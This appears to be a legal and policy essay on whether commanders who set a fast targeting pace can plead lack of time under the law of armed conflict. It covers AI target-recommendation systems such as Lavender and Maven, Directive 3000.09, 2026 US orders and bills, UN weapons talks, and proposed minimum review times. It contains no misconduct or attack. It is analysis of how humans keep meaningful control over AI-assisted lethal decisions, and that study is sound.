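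The duty to cancel a strike has little effect if nobody looks at the target again after approving it. In Gaza, the air force bombed a house seven hours after staff had last placed the suspect there, and another look might have spared the two families inside.

The treaty binds Britain, Australia, Ukraine and most NATO members, and it bound Yugoslavia in 1999. It doesn't bind the United States or Iran, which signed but never ratified it, or Israel, which never signed. All three must still follow customary law, the rules that states accept as binding without a treaty. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, treat the duty to verify targets as customary law. The American and Israeli governments don't regard every clause of the treaty as custom, but they also accept a duty to take feasible precautions, so the disagreement is about how much the duty requires.

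When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States uses much the same definition. Neither sets a minimum time for review, because the time needed depends on the circumstances. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a tank that is firing, while an hour may be too little to find out who lives in a block of flats.

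### Who chose the pace?

On one reading, the available-time reading, a court should judge an officer by the time he actually had. The words "at the time" in the definition support this, and so does the case of the German general Lothar Rendulic. In 1944 he ordered his troops to lay waste to northern Norway because he believed that Soviet forces were pursuing him. He was wrong, but American judges at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because they assessed his decision by the facts as they appeared to him. This approach protects officers from being judged in hindsight. But Rendulic's mistake was about the enemy, so the case doesn't settle how to judge a commander who creates the time pressure himself.

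Under the other, chosen-pace reading, a commander who set the pace without military necessity can't plead lack of time. Article 57 applies to people who plan attacks, including whoever decided how many targets to strike that day and how many staff would check them. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similarly broad view of command, writing that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets. The committee still recommended against investigating NATO's air campaign, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy, and its report doesn't bind any court because it was advice to a prosecutor.

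Bo and Dorsey come close to saying that militaries choose to move fast rather than being forced to. They put "need" in quotation marks when writing about the need for speed, and argue that fast decisions can leave too little time for precautions, whether or not AI is involved. In one of their examples, an Israeli source said that the army sometimes chose to shell a wide area around a mobile phone's location, killing civilians, rather than do the extra work of finding the exact spot.

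Bo and Dorsey also question the military theory behind the push for speed. Officers often say they must get through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) faster than the enemy does. Bo and Dorsey cite critics who say the idea suits certain tactical settings, such as combat between aircraft, but doesn't transfer well to cities. They also cite Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, two advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, who recommend "tactical patience" because forces that wait can see more, understand more and develop more options. This advice is about fighting well and sparing civilians, and it doesn't set a waiting period.

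The chosen-pace reading is weakest in its reliance on the phrase "without military necessity", because almost any commander can give a military reason for speed. For example, striking 1,000 targets on the first day of a war may destroy launchers before the enemy can hide them. A court couldn't ignore that reason, because the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. It would have to decide whether the advantage justified the checks that staff skipped, and no international court appears to have ruled on that question. It would be more practical to ask, for each kind of target, what the force would have lost by waiting.

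### A man at home and a launcher about to fire

Suppose software identifies 300 men as members of an armed group, and each of them sleeps at home with his family. Ten reviewers working a 12-hour shift have 120 hours in total. If the commander wants to strike all 300 houses tonight, they can spend 24 minutes on each house. If he spreads the strikes over five nights, they can spend two hours on each.

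On the available-time reading, the reviewer has 24 minutes, and a court would ask only whether he used them well. On the chosen-pace reading, the commander must also explain what he gains by striking everyone tonight. He has an answer if the men plan to attack tomorrow, or if they will all go into hiding once the first house is hit. If most of them are junior members who will be at home next week, he would seem to lose little by waiting.

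Suppose a crew is preparing to fire a rocket launcher at a town and the reviewer has seven minutes. Under both readings, a short check is lawful because the enemy set the deadline, provided the reviewer uses it to confirm that the object is a launcher and to look for civilians nearby. This check is also easier than one on a man at home, because the reviewer can see a launcher in the picture but can't see whether a man belongs to an armed group.

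American practice makes a similar distinction, according to Brian Cox, the former military lawyer who answered Elliott. He wrote that staff need a formal collateral damage estimate for deliberate targets, a shortened one for dynamic targets, and none when defending troops, although the law of armed conflict applies in all three situations. The chosen-pace reading could still matter for the launcher if the commander had left one reviewer to watch ten launchers to save staff.

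The two readings may give the same answer in the case of B., the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. The army's staffing suggests that he or a colleague could have looked for longer. If so, more checking was feasible even on the available-time reading, which excuses only a reviewer who had no more time. Whether the law also covers the person who gave the reviewer too much to do is a harder question. If it doesn't, a commander can make a check "unfeasible" by overloading the people who would carry it out.

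Neither reading makes a criminal conviction likely. A state can breach its duty to verify a target without any individual having committed a war crime, because prosecutors generally have to prove what the accused knew or intended. It would be hard to convict an overworked reviewer who approved a strike on a family home in good faith, or a commander who never saw the file.

### Can faster tools satisfy the duty?

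Some lawyers think AI-assisted targeting can comply with the law. Cox argued that the Israeli army may have used its technology to do so while choosing better targets, which can reduce harm to civilians. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whom Elliott quotes, describe Lavender and the Gospel as only "a very preliminary" part of the process. Lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the systems' suggestions, and Mimran says the reviewers sometimes send suggestions back.

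On this view, the first stage can be fast as long as the whole process verifies the target. Article 57 does not require a person to do every check by hand. But the argument depends on the later stages having enough time, and faster software at the first stage gives them more candidates to examine.

A more doubtful article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, argues that generating target suggestions rapidly can appear to fall short of the obligation to exhaust all feasible means of avoiding civilian harm. This puts the problem too early in the process, because doing so harms nobody by itself and the duty to verify concerns what staff do before they attack.

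Faster tools may also increase what the law requires. If a check used to take a day, a commander could sometimes say that it wasn't practicable, but that argument fails once software can do it in seconds. If a program could compare an old target record with a recent satellite image, a strike like the one on the school in Minab would be much harder to defend. By this reasoning, an army with better software must check each target more than before, and it can't use all the time it saves for additional strikes.

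### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons must pass two additional reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive doesn't extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They say such software has received little scrutiny because people assume that a system which only advises leaves human judgement intact.

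Extending the directive to this software would not guarantee anyone time to review a target. The directive requires designers to leave a weapon's users "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who says this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person can meet that standard by assessing the area and launching a weapon that then works by itself.

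Even officials describe the directive inconsistently. In June 2026 a defence official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A former official whose office rewrote the directive calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth (War on the Rocks, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The former official's account fits the directive's wording better. The current official may have been describing military practice, which could change without a change to the directive.

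Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose requiring operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. They don't suggest a minimum time, and lawyers could argue about what "carefully" means, as they do with "feasible". But an army that had to review each target could not adopt a whole list just because a sample of it had proved 90 percent accurate, as Israeli officers say theirs did with Lavender.

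### Orders, doctrine and bills in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to its use. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The order has no rule about how much time people must have to do this, and the ability is of little use without time to act. On September 16, almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force.

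The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify them within 30 days when it waives the directive for a particular weapon. These duties help Congress notice when the rules are loosened, but they don't require the Pentagon to report how quickly staff approve targets that Maven Smart System recommends.

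The armed forces' targeting manual also changed in April 2026, when the Pentagon quietly approved a new version. The latest public edition is still the one from 2018, but journalists who obtained the new version describe it in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the new manual, AI will shorten the time from detection to strike and "increase the tempo of operations". It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

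Two other passages bear on review time. One makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use, which supports the view that a commander answers for the pace he sets. The other describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. A strike now requires someone's approval. With monitoring alone, it would go ahead unless the person noticed a problem in time, so a reviewer too busy to look would in effect approve it. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

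Congress has considered a rule that would cover decision support systems. The Senate's June 2026 version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. Because the ban would cover planning as well as weapons, it would close part of the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. But the bill used the directive's phrase without explaining it, so a commander could still argue that 20 seconds of review was appropriate.

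*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law currently makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", and that the Pentagon's current approach is to sprint. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy, from the Biden administration, already listed fast "kill chains" among its aims, according to Military Times.

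### The UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement and is to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. States in these talks often propose limits on how long and over how large an area an autonomous weapon may operate, so that a person can still intervene. According to Kahn, the draft mentions automation bias.

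These proposals address time for human judgement only once a weapon is operating on its own. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons would leave out Lavender and Maven Smart System, because a person approves each strike. Bo and Dorsey pointed out this omission in 2024 but advised against adding decision support systems to the talks, since that could delay progress on autonomous weapons. They preferred to have those systems discussed in the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The two lawyers later joined Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz in a submission to the UN that asks states to reassert human legal reasoning in military decisions. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* describes the submission.

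Other lawyers want to apply "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, to decision support systems as well. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure, limited attention and opaque software can together leave people with little influence over a decision that is formally theirs. Unlike "a human in the loop", their standard would let an investigator ask whether the person approving a strike had enough time to disagree.

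### What a fixed number would do

ARI, an American advocacy group, has proposed requiring a default five-second delay before lethal decisions on people or vehicles, unless the decision is time-critical. Defences against incoming fire would be exempt because they must act before it arrives. The group is mainly concerned about automation that acts at machine speed and leaves a person no time to decide, and five seconds would at least give them some.

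A five-second delay would change very little as a rule for reviewing target lists. One person could make 720 decisions an hour and still comply. B.'s 20-second check would have been four times as long as required, and a reviewer could have gone through all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 51 hours. Reviewers could also wait out the delay without opening the file.

A 30-minute minimum would force a real change in reviewing the strike on the man at home, but reviewers could not meet it for the launcher, so any serious minimum needs exceptions. ARI's proposal allows waivers for operational need. This reopens the argument about what is "feasible", because a commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day will usually believe he needs them. Unless someone outside his command grants the waivers, he will be judging his own reasons for haste.
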